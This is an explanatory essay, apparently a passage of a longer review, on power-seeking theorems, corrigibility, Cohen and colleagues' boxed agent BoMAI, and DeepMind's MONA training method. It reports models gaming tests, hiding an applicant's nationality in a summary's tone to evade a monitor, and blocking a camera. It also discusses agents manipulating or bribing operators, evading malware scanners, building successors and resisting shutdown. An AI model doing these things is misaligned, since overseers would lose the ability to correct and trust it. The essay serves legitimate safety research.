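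Turner found the same pattern in a larger example. An agent looks at an image of four black or white pixels and flips one of them at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it dies, and nothing it does afterward affects what it sees. With utilities over observation histories, staying alive leaves $4^{49}$ possible histories and dying leaves one, so at most about one in $3 \times 10^{29}$ rearrangements of any utility function favours dying. If the agent is instead rewarded for states and maximises its average reward, only the last image matters. A living agent can end on any of 16 images and a dead agent on only one, so up to 1/17 of the rearrangements may favour dying.

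Turner proves that the tendency disappears in environments without randomness when utility is defined over action-observation histories, which include both what the agent does and what it sees. Swapping the utilities of the histories that follow one first action with those that follow another reverses the agent's choice, so neither action has an advantage. He likens the behaviour of a typical optimal agent with such a utility to random twitching. He thinks much the same holds in environments with randomness but did not work through that case.

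What the agent observes can matter as much as what it can do. If the brick robot kept a log of its commands even while it was off, four observation histories would be possible after it switched off, and the chance that continuing is best would fall from 4/5 to 1/2. Turner made a similar point about a chatbot modelled as an agent that only adds text to a conversation. If the state is the entire transcript so far and the conversation never ends, the chatbot's optimal policies have no particular tendency to seek power. Including the world outside the transcript in the model could give a different result.

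An achievement reward is also an objective over histories, but only up to the deadline. Suppose designers give each observation history up to the deadline its own random value. If the deadline comes after both brick-laying steps, the chance that continuing is best is 4/5, slightly higher than with a random utility over final states. If the deadline comes after one brick-laying step, the possible histories are switching off, laying no brick and laying one brick, so the chance is 2/3. If it comes right after the choice to switch off or continue, the chance is 1/2. If the robot makes that choice after the deadline, both options always have the same value. So in this example, the deadline weakens the robot's reason to keep running, while scoring histories instead of final states slightly strengthens it.

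### What random objectives can and cannot show

Designers don't choose objectives at random. If the robot gets one point for each brick it lays, continuing is certain to be best, whichever row of the table describes the reward. Switching off is certain to be best if nothing else earns the robot a point.

The figure of 1/2 therefore doesn't guarantee that scoring actions is safe. Someone who knew how the environment worked could turn any utility over final states into one over sequences of actions, by giving each sequence the utility of the state it leads to. With that utility, the coffee robot would still take control of the room to protect a cup until step 1,000. Adding actions to the objective would not solve the whole problem of power-seeking, a possibility one reader asked Turner about, because the tendency disappears only on average, across a huge number of objectives that mostly reward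 meaningless sequences. The objectives people would want to give an agent are a tiny fraction of these, and many of them reward results in the world.

Counting rearrangements is also a questionable guide to which objectives are likely. A commenter asked whether the results would still hold if simpler objectives were more probable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and co-author of the original theorems, first argued that they would, because a rearranged objective would be only slightly more complicated than the one it came from. Another commenter replied that a program would have to represent the whole environment to find the right rearrangement, which could make the new objective far less probable. Shah withdrew his argument but still expected something similar to be true in practice.

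Turner notes that practical reward functions usually depend on a few features, such as how many swords and keys the player has. Most rearrangements of such a function could not be written in terms of those features. His counts also depend on how finely the model divides up the world. Another commenter pointed out, and Turner agreed, that if one part of a model is much more detailed than another, the detailed part contains more outcomes and so seems more likely to contain the best one.

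Still, the theorems explain something that happens in practice. Beal and Smith had a chess program evaluate positions with random numbers instead of human knowledge of the game. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far. A move that leaves a player more options leads to more positions, and so is more likely to lead to one with a very high random number. The program therefore tended to keep its pieces mobile, which is useful in real chess, but it had no such tendency when it looked only one move ahead.

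It is harder to draw conclusions about trained AI systems. In a 2023 note added to *The More Power At Stake*, Turner wrote that the post is correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because the reward used in training need not become the trained system's goal. Turner and Tadepalli more carefully treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the agents it produces. But to apply their results to advanced agents, they must also assume that different rewards would lead to different internal goals, an assumption they call speculation.

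Even a theorem about trained agents would cover only part of the argument for catastrophic risk. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out a well-known version of that argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Two of its premises are that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. Counting reward functions supports neither premise.

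For a designer with a particular objective in mind, the theorems are most useful as a warning about mistakes. If nearly every objective of a certain kind favours staying on, then an objective of that kind that is wrong by accident probably does too. But an intended objective with a small error differs from one chosen at random, so how far this warning applies depends on the kinds of errors designers make.

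### Why histories allow any behaviour

More fundamentally, knowing that an agent's objective is "over histories" tells us little about what the agent will do. Shah argued in 2018, as Steven Byrnes recounts in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), that any behavior is optimal under some preferences over complete histories. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what the policy prescribes and 0 to all others, which makes that policy optimal. This works for an agent that switches off without resisting, one that takes over the world, and one that only twitches.

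Shah was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to control advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that an agent that doesn't act as though it maximises some utility function will waste resources by its own standards. One of his examples is a person who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom pizza, then another cent to swap back, and keeps going. After 100 swaps, the person has spent a dollar and has the same pizza as at the start.

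Byrnes points out that this is wasteful only if the person cares about which pizza they end up with. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth wastes nothing by paying a dollar for 100 trips. An observer who sees only the swaps can't tell whether the customer cares about the pizza or the trips.

Shah notes that the standard expected utility theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, starts from an agent's preferences over a set of outcomes. Those outcomes can be states or histories, and limiting them to states is an extra assumption. The theorem therefore does not show that a capable agent will care about the distant future. An argument for that claim needs other support, such as the kind of work people want the agent to do.

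Shah's construction also gives designers little practical help. To reward exactly the right policy, they would already have to know the right action in every situation. The construction shows that some objective over histories would make an agent safe to switch off, but not how to find one that also makes the agent useful.

### Paperclips and people in control

Byrnes suggested one way to look for such an objective. He wanted a corrigible agent, one that lets people turn it off or change its goals and keeps its off-switch working. He suspected that this is impossible for an agent that cares only about future states, because people's ability to turn off an AI when they want to isn't a property of the final state.

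His example is an agent that gives each plan it considers two scores. One measures how well the plan fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe, and the other measures how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The agent combines the scores, for example with a weighted average, and carries out the plan with the best result.

Suppose the agent could take control from people, build paperclips for a century without interference, and then give control back. The word "remain" matters here because people would be in control at the end but would not have remained in control. The table shows how this distinction changes the agent's choice if both scores run from 0 to 1 and count equally.

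| Plan | Paperclips | Average if people must remain in control | Average if people must ultimately be in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory that people supervise | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Take control and return it after a century | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Take control for good | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An objective that scores only the state of the world at the end of the century can't distinguish the first two plans by who is in control, because people are in charge at that time under both. The final state does contain memories and records of what happened, and a complete physical description of it might in principle be enough to reconstruct the past. But an agent that cared only about those traces would have a reason to remove them, whereas a cover-up would not help an agent that cared about what happened during the century.

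The weights also matter, because if control counts for less than a third of the total, permanently taking control scores higher than the supervised factory. If the paperclip score had no upper limit, enough paperclips could outweigh any fixed penalty for losing control. An agent of this kind therefore needs either a bounded paperclip score or a rule for combining the scores that doesn't let one outweigh the other.

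Byrnes's agent has no deadline, and part of its objective is still a future-state utility. Its desire for paperclips gives it a reason to gain power and keep running, and the other score is supposed to prevent it from acting on that reason against people's wishes. Designers could also add a score for human control to an achievement reward, such as the one for the ten-minute laundry task. This would give the robot a reason not to disable its off-switch during those ten minutes, which Dalrymple's timer doesn't.

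### Preferences about a switch that nobody presses

One commenter thought Byrnes's idea of control would lead to manipulation. Whether people can turn off an AI depends on what would happen if they tried, but a history contains only what actually happens. If nobody presses the off switch, the history doesn't show whether it would have worked.

Byrnes replied by ranking three histories. His first choice would be not to press the switch, his second to press it and have the AI turn off, and his last to press it and have the AI stay on. The commenter answered that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to influence whether Byrnes pressed the switch. Suppose the three histories are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and there is a 30% chance that he will press it. An AI that always turns off when asked has an expected value of 0.94, but it could get 1 by talking him out of pressing the switch.

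Making the first two histories equally valuable would remove that reason, but only while the switch works. If the switch broke, the AI could repair it or persuade people never to use it, and either would earn the full score. The objective requires only that both events happen, the press and the AI turning off, or that neither does, whereas people want pressing the switch to cause the AI to turn off.

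Byrnes then proposed judging the whole history from the outside by how corrigible the AI is. Histories in which it manipulates people would score badly, and the judgement could also depend on what the AI is trying to do. The commenter accepted that this could make the AI corrigible in principle, but saw a problem if the history includes the AI's own reasoning. The highest-ranked history might be one in which the AI simply follows a certain strategy. An AI that finds that strategy by searching through many is reasoning differently, so it can't bring about that history.

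The same commenter cited Turner's finding that preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This finding, illustrated by the comparison between 4/5 and 3/4 in the brick example, is about randomly chosen preferences. Byrnes chose his score for control because it counts against taking power, so Turner's finding is not strong evidence against that score. It does suggest what might happen if the agent's idea of control were badly wrong.

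Another commenter said that corrigibility concerns what an AI would do in many possible situations, so designers should judge its policy instead of the one history that results. Other proposals change which histories an agent compares, for example by giving it preferences only between histories of equal length.

### Learning what control means

Byrnes's agent also has to learn what "the humans will remain in control" means. He expects it to learn this from books and videos, as people learn what it means to go to a football game. The idea of going to a football game includes what a person does now, what they will do later and what they expect to happen afterward. People can easily recognise whether a plan fits that idea, though nobody has written it as a formula.

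Such ideas can break down in unfamiliar situations. For example, if people approve every decision but rely on the AI to explain what the decisions mean, it is unclear whether they remain in control. Byrnes suggests that the agent could notice when the things it associates with control no longer go together, then either give the plan a lower score or ask a person. He calls this an important and hard open question. He is also not sure that remaining in control is the right idea, and suggests that designers might add others, such as being helpful or behaving as the programmers intended.

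Byrnes is more confident that the agent would not deliberately rewrite itself or build a successor that ignores people, because a plan to do either would score badly on control. This is an advantage over an achievement reward, which gives an agent no reason to avoid leaving a successor running after the deadline. The agent also wouldn't need a precise definition of a successor, since the score covers any way that people could lose control. But it would have to recognise that the plan leads to a loss of control, and Byrnes concedes that it might still build such a successor by accident.

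Such an agent might not be able to compete with one that cares only about future states. Byrnes accepts that an agent that cares only about paperclips will make more of them. He doesn't see this as a flaw in his design, because any restriction puts an AI at some disadvantage. For example, an AI that wants people to flourish can't remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines from rusting. He argues that his agent could still invent things, make long-term plans and fix its own code. People also care about more than future states, and they invented rocket engines. He worries more that making the agent reliable might require constant human supervision, which could slow it down.

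### What Yudkowsky assumes

Byrnes presented his agent as an answer to Yudkowsky, who had described corrigibility as "anti-natural" for a powerful AI. Byrnes's impression was that Yudkowsky expects such AIs to have preferences only over future states. Byrnes agrees that they will care about the distant future, and criticises people who think a powerful AI could be built that never does. He disagrees only with the claim that they must care about nothing else.

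A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that researchers had already tried objectives over histories. The off-switch model in *Corrigibility*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, defines utility over a history of action, observation and action. Armstrong's indifference method also uses rewards that depend on histories. Byrnes revised his post, but still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AIs to care only about long-term results.

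The argument resumed in 2025, when another commenter said that Byrnes had misunderstood Yudkowsky. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky thinks of utilities over whole worlds, including how they unfold over time. For example, an agent could want diamonds while the stars last and paperclips afterward. Byrnes replied that this still counts as caring only about future states. By his definition, an agent can care about the years 3000 and 4000 and still have purely future-state preferences, as long as what happens while it carries out its plan doesn't greatly affect its choice.

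Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Byrnes also cited Yudkowsky's argument that an AI unsure of what people want may stop deferring to them once it has learned enough. Byrnes thought the argument made sense only if the AI cares purely about how things turn out. The commenter was not convinced and gave more weight to the model in *Corrigibility*, but agreed that Yudkowsky assumes utilities are about worlds and that this might be worth questioning.

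The model in *Corrigibility* is the strongest evidence either of them offered about whether histories solve the problem. Its objective could already depend on whether people had pressed the button and how the agent responded, yet *Corrigibility* found no utility function that met all the paper's conditions. Letting an objective depend on histories is therefore not enough. Byrnes's hope depends on the content of his particular score for control, which he has not written as a formula.

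The commenter asked Byrnes to formalise the idea of control, at least for a toy environment that left out most of the real world. The commenter argued that if the idea is consistent, it should be possible to write it down, and that if it is inconsistent, the agent might gradually exploit the inconsistencies in pursuit of paperclips. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise such ideas, but that human brains use them all the time. He said he had meant only to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of it.

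## Training on reward that ends with the episode or the step

Byrnes's agent would need a reliable concept of human control. Two other designs avoid that need by limiting how much of the future can affect the agent's reward. In one, the reward depends only on what happens during a single session in a sealed room, and in the other, it depends only on a single action. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience how to earn reward.

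### An agent and its operator in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its text to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps.

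While the door is shut, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and enters a reward of zero for every remaining step before the door opens. When an operator returns and starts the next episode, the door locks again. The agent keeps what it has learned, but it now tries to maximize only the new episode's reward.

Suppose the agent prints instructions that would give it control of a bank if the operator followed them. The operator can't follow them until the door opens, and by then nothing can change the rewards for that episode. The agent therefore has no incentive to control the bank under the causal-path criterion, because no path leads from its text through the outside world to a reward it is trying to maximise. Events outside could affect the next episode, for example by putting the operator in a better mood,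 but the agent gives no weight to the next episode's rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have a reason to take over the world to tamper with its reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore present BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

The exception covers only the world outside the room, so the agent still has the usual reasons to seek influence inside it. If an episode has 100 steps worth up to one point each and the operator leaves after 60, the agent loses up to 40 points. It therefore has a reason to keep the operator there, whether by being helpful, lying or frightening them. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

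Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people could safely correct such deception by trial and error. If a solution turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better can go in to evaluate a new one. In the next episode, the team can ask the agent for the best argument against the new solution. The agent loses nothing by attacking its earlier proposal, because it has already received the reward for that proposal.

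### What the operator carries out of the room

The agent might try to exploit the operator's life outside the room. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that threatens to cause damage there unless the operator gives it a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

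A bribe would be harder to defend against. The agent could offer the operator the code for a very profitable trading program in exchange for a reward of 1 at every remaining step. The agent gains nothing from what the program does later, but the operator does, and so has a reason to carry out the plan. Wentworth described this kind of trade. The operator could read the code before giving any reward, and so wouldn't need to trust the agent. Designers could send in several operators to watch each other. They could also let nobody take the agent's text out of the room, but then nobody outside could use its work.

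### Where the agent thinks its reward comes from

The argument for the sealed room is based on how the reward really works, which BoMAI has to learn. It begins with a huge collection of world-models, programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. Each has a starting probability, which the agent updates as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, the agent takes the most probable world-model and plans as though it were true. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when the agent expects to learn more from it.

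Cohen and colleagues prove that if the collection includes a correct model of the world and of the mentor, the probability that the mentor takes over falls to zero over time. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

But a world-model can predict everything the agent sees and still be wrong about where reward comes from. In one world-model, the reward is the number that the operator types, while in another it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with that cell, the two numbers have always been equal, so nothing in the agent's experience can show which model is right. The models' predictions differ only for plans that the agent hasn't tried. For example, the agent could trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the memory cell. This plan earns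 nothing under the first model but could earn the maximum reward under the second.

An agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to gain power outside the room, even though the room worked as designed. Its mistake resembles the clerk's late recording of the coffee robot's point at step 20, except that here the late record exists only in the agent's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties in a causal diagram don't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about causes.

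### A penalty on memory

Since evidence can't rule out the wrong model, Cohen and colleagues make it less probable from the start. A world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ memory cells during an episode, while it turns the agent's actions into predicted rewards. The model's starting probability is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where the designers choose $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

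A model that correctly represents the source of reward can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute the changes there afterwards. The tampering model's reward prediction depends on what the operator will do outside, so it has to compute the operator's departure, the process and the change to the memory cell during the episode, which should take extra memory.

Suppose the tampering model needs ten more cells than the correct model but would otherwise be a million times more probable, perhaps because its program is shorter. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the extra cells divide its probability by 1,024, so it is still almost 1,000 times more probable than the correct model. If $\beta$ is 0.1, they divide its probability by ten billion, so the correct model is 10,000 times more probable.

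Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, the agent's world-model is always benign}) = 1$$

Designers can therefore choose a $\beta$ small enough to make it as likely as they want that the agent will eventually stop having ambitions outside the room. The theorem doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be or how many episodes this will take.

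The proof assumes that any model that predicts accurately enough but is not benign needs more memory during episodes than a perfectly accurate model does. It then shows that a small enough $\beta$ eventually rules out every model that needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one. If the assumption is true, this includes all the dangerous models.

The assumption is plausible, because it should take more memory to model the room and the world outside than to model the room alone. But a slightly inaccurate model could simplify the room and use the memory saved for a rough picture of the outside. The assumption is that these savings are never enough once the model has to be very accurate, which nobody has proved. The penalty also applies only to memory, so a program could avoid some of it by recalculating things instead of storing them. Among programs that scored above the median on a public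 leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that those for larger environments used more memory. They offer this as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, but it is very different from a test on models of people and computers.

A harsh penalty also lowers the starting probability of the correct model, since that model needs some memory too. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound on how much the agent will rely on its mentor, and this bound is inversely proportional to that probability. With a very small $\beta$, the agent may therefore take much longer to become competent.

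Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before the theorem applies. A mentor can easily teach the agent that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect the agent to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans in the outside world, which it never observes directly. This seems likely, but it is a guess about the order in which an unfamiliar kind of program will learn things.

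Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and an enormous number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to the minimax algorithm for games, which was impractical for chess in its pure form but led to programs that play well. They expect that a practical version could far outperform its mentor, for example by finding cancer treatments in data that people had not fully understood. But its reward would depend on whether the operator found a treatment convincing that day, not on whether it worked a year later.

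### Reinforcing one step at a time

Much of the work people want from AI systems requires them to act outside a sealed room. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a training method for such systems. It shortens the period covered by reward to a single step, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website.

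Training on reward that ends with the step is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. At least two of the steps must work together, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence. Designers can often correct a hack once they notice it, but a very capable agent may find strategies that they don't understand well enough to recognise as hacks.

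In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action $a$ in state $s_i$ according to the reward it brings at once plus all the reward that follows:

$$r(s_i, a) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \delta^{\,j-i} \, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\delta$ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

The immediate reward for the step is $r^I$. The approval, $r^A$, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another AI system, but has to judge the action without seeing what it led to.

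The change to the training procedure is small. The agent still works through whole tasks. Afterwards, the training program splits the record of each task into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the separate steps. If the agent disables a check at step 3 and gets more reward at step 8 as a result, the later reward never reinforces the action at step 3.

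Farquhar and colleagues use the causal-path criterion to prove that an agent with MONA's objective has an incentive to control its immediate surroundings, its reward and its approval, but nothing at later steps. The ordinary objective gives an agent an incentive to control every state and reward until the episode ends. An agent trained with MONA still has a reason to mislead its overseer about the present step.

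MONA's deadline moves forward with each step, and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem this makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time. That would be a problem if the agent tried to constrain its later choices, but an agent that gives no weight to later steps wouldn't give up anything to control them. The problem could return with a longer window. If the window is five steps, the agent's best action at step 1 depends on its action at step 5, which depends on rewards up to step 9. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be milder than ordinary long-term planning, but say its effects are hard to predict.

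### Writing tests for one's own code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests to check whether a program solved the problem, then wrote a program and received a reward for each test the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct. This copy was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the model being trained could cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass.

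The training set had 649 problems, and the evaluation set had another 500. Gemini could already solve most problems like these, which would have left it little to learn, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected training in subtle ways.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to write easy tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it had never seen. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

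Some made-up scores show why. In the experiment, the reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.95 and easy tests 0.90, and the agent's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 |
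| Easy | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is higher. MONA reinforces the first step using only that step's reward, which is 0.095 for the thorough tests and 0.090 for the easy ones, so it favours the thorough tests.

If the rater gave both sets of tests the same score, MONA wouldn't train the model to prefer either. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner answered that the model would be unlikely to begin by writing trivial tests, and that MONA wouldn't push it towards them. He also thought the rater probably gave more comprehensive tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this realistic, because a person who couldn't fully evaluate the tests would still find it odd if they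 were all alike.

This limits what the result shows. Both methods used the same rater, so the difference between them came from MONA's shorter horizon, which removed the reward for setting up the hack. But something else had to make the agent prefer good tests, either the rater's mild bias or the model's existing habits. A rater that slightly preferred the easy tests would have trained the agent to write them.

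### Hiding an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary

The second setting also used Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent read an invented loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately made the data unfair. The applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, but whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so it could average 1 by using nationality but at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by ignoring it.

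With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4 while its penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the finances of a 38-year-old Welsh teacher favourably, though her income was $61,468 and her expenses were $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that her extremely low margin needed careful consideration.

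To check that nationality was causing the decisions, they changed the nationality on the applications and kept everything else, including the correct answer, the same. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4 before and after the change. In this experiment, the only approval for the summary came from the monitor, which judged a single narrow point, so even very limited foresight was enough to train a useful agent. The model could already write a sensible summary, which helped.

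### Blocking a camera

The third setting is based on a toy model that Armstrong published in 2015. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It gets one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. However, the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

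Because this setting was simple, Farquhar and colleagues could vary how far ahead the agent planned. With good approval and a horizon of one step, it put one box in the hole and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but they still found a horizon at which it did well without cheating. In a variant where the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it could plan further ahead without cheating, because the hack took longer to set up.

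In experiments with neural networks on the task, two of three ordinary training runs produced agents that blocked the camera, while MONA produced the intended behaviour. Another test started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This is good evidence that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack, since this agent was already using it.

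The approval in these experiments came from a planner that could already identify the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent project, studied an overseer that had to learn this from examples. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The difference between their predictions was the approval.

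| Training method | Training steps | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | about 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the ideal planner | about 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows don't independently confirm the original result, because Heath took them from data the MONA team released. The 91.5% also can't be an average over the three original runs, since one of them never learned to cheat. In the last row, the agent usually failed to do anything useful, so it had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for less than a hundredth as long and ran most settings only once, so it's unclear whether longer training would have made it more capable, more inclined to cheat, or both.

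### How the future returns through the overseer's approval

MONA can bring back some of the incentives it was meant to remove, because the overseer's approval relies on a forecast of how useful an action will be. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan applications by having a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then using the result as the approval for the summary. The agent's own later decisions still had no effect on the summary's reward. But the agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy used the hint to make the "correct" decision more often.

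Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, which they expect to become less safe as approval depends more on real outcomes. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer judges whether the action would help if the agent continued, without observing what the agent does next. They expect this to be the right choice often. The overseer could also rely on a prediction market or simulate the rest of the task. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

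In the prediction market, a better forecast can make things worse. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only the prediction and approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

Filan raised a similar objection with Lindner, one that Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had made in 2020. Suppose an AI is writing a book and an overseer approves its first paragraph after imagining the rest. If the overseer foresees that the book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda for AI, the approval rewards the AI for starting to write propaganda. Lindner agreed that the best policy under MONA could include this kind of long-term hacking. But he argued that training is unlikely to find it, because the first steps of a hack usually look strange to people and earn less approval than ordinary work.

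Filan then suggested a case in which training might find it gradually. An AI makes chemicals, one of which makes people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer imagines trying it, foresees giving it a thumbs up, and so approves it now. Each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner had no answer within this scenario, and said the outcome was leaking into the approval. They agreed that this requires an overseer who knows enough to foresee a good result, but not enough to see that it will come about in a bad way. Lindner thought this combination would be uncommon. It seems more likely when overseers have powerful forecasting tools that don't explain their predictions.

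This problem also seems likely to arise when an agent delegates its work. Filan imagined an AI that proposes handing a task to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer may approve because they can tell that the optimiser will achieve its goal, even if they can't tell how. The agent would then have a reason to build a successor, although it would get no reward for anything the successor did later. Designers could tell overseers never to approve new optimisers, but Filan pointed out that it is hard to notice when someone is making one, since even talking to friends might count. Armstrong had met the same difficulty when he tried to define subagents.

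What the overseer forecasts can therefore matter as much as how far ahead training looks, and approval needs a deadline for the same reason that reward does. Suppose MONA is used to train the coffee-fetching robot. If the overseer estimates the chance that a full cup will be in the room at step 1,000, it should give 0.81 to taking control of the room first and 0.18 to acting plainly. Training on single steps would then teach the robot to take control. If the overseer instead estimates the chance of delivery by step 10, it should give 0.85 to taking control and 0.90 to acting plainly, and the robot would learn to act plainly.

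The same applies to shutdown. If an overseer forecast how well the task will go while accounting for the chance that someone switches off the agent, a step that makes the agent harder to switch off would look useful. If the overseer assumed that nobody would interfere, the step wouldn't improve the forecast. But human overseers have an advantage over a fixed reward function because, no matter how much coffee an agent would deliver, they can refuse to approve of it if it locks people out.

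### What short-sighted training gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how capable MONA can make an agent. Both assume that training works perfectly and that the approval for an action is the total reward an expert could expect to earn afterwards. First, the agent will earn at least as much as the expert from every state, because at each step it takes the action with the highest approval. An agent trained to imitate the expert can only do as well as the expert. Second, if the expert is optimal, the agent will be too.

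The second result offers limited reassurance because "optimal" refers to the reward as the designers wrote it. In the grid with the camera, an expert optimal for that reward would block the camera, and approval based on that expert would teach the agent to do the same. Filan made the general point that such approval turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer's approval is safe only if it differs from that expert's where the expert would exploit flaws in the reward.

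The agent therefore gives up strategies that work well but that its overseer wouldn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned the move, because people wouldn't have approved of it in advance.

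Filan, who follows computer Go, thought that this example made MONA look worse than it is. Lee and the commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously immediately. Filan thought some of the openings that Go programs discovered were better examples, because people could see their value only after playing through about ten more moves. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead, in a game that often lasts about 200, might therefore recover much of the lost performance. He proposed testing this by training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far the first could surpass the second.

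Lindner was hopeful because people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. He often sees a student's research proposal and thinks it is a great idea he wouldn't have had. An agent trained on his approval might therefore become a better researcher than he is, though he didn't claim it would match the best agent that ordinary training could produce with a well-specified reward.

How much usefulness MONA loses also depends on whether the reward was right. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a winning strategy is good even if people can't understand it. In the programming experiment, the reward was flawed, and the agent with the lower score wrote the better programs. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA, because developers could probably still find and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

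They expected this to change as systems became more capable. They imagined that an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training for setting off the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to an overseer, even one who had never thought about scanners.

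MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed the right answer for each test, and the researchers relied on a penalty for long programs to discourage this. A chatbot can also flatter its users in a single step. Designers have to make each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues note that this may require very short steps for an AI far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short they would need to be.

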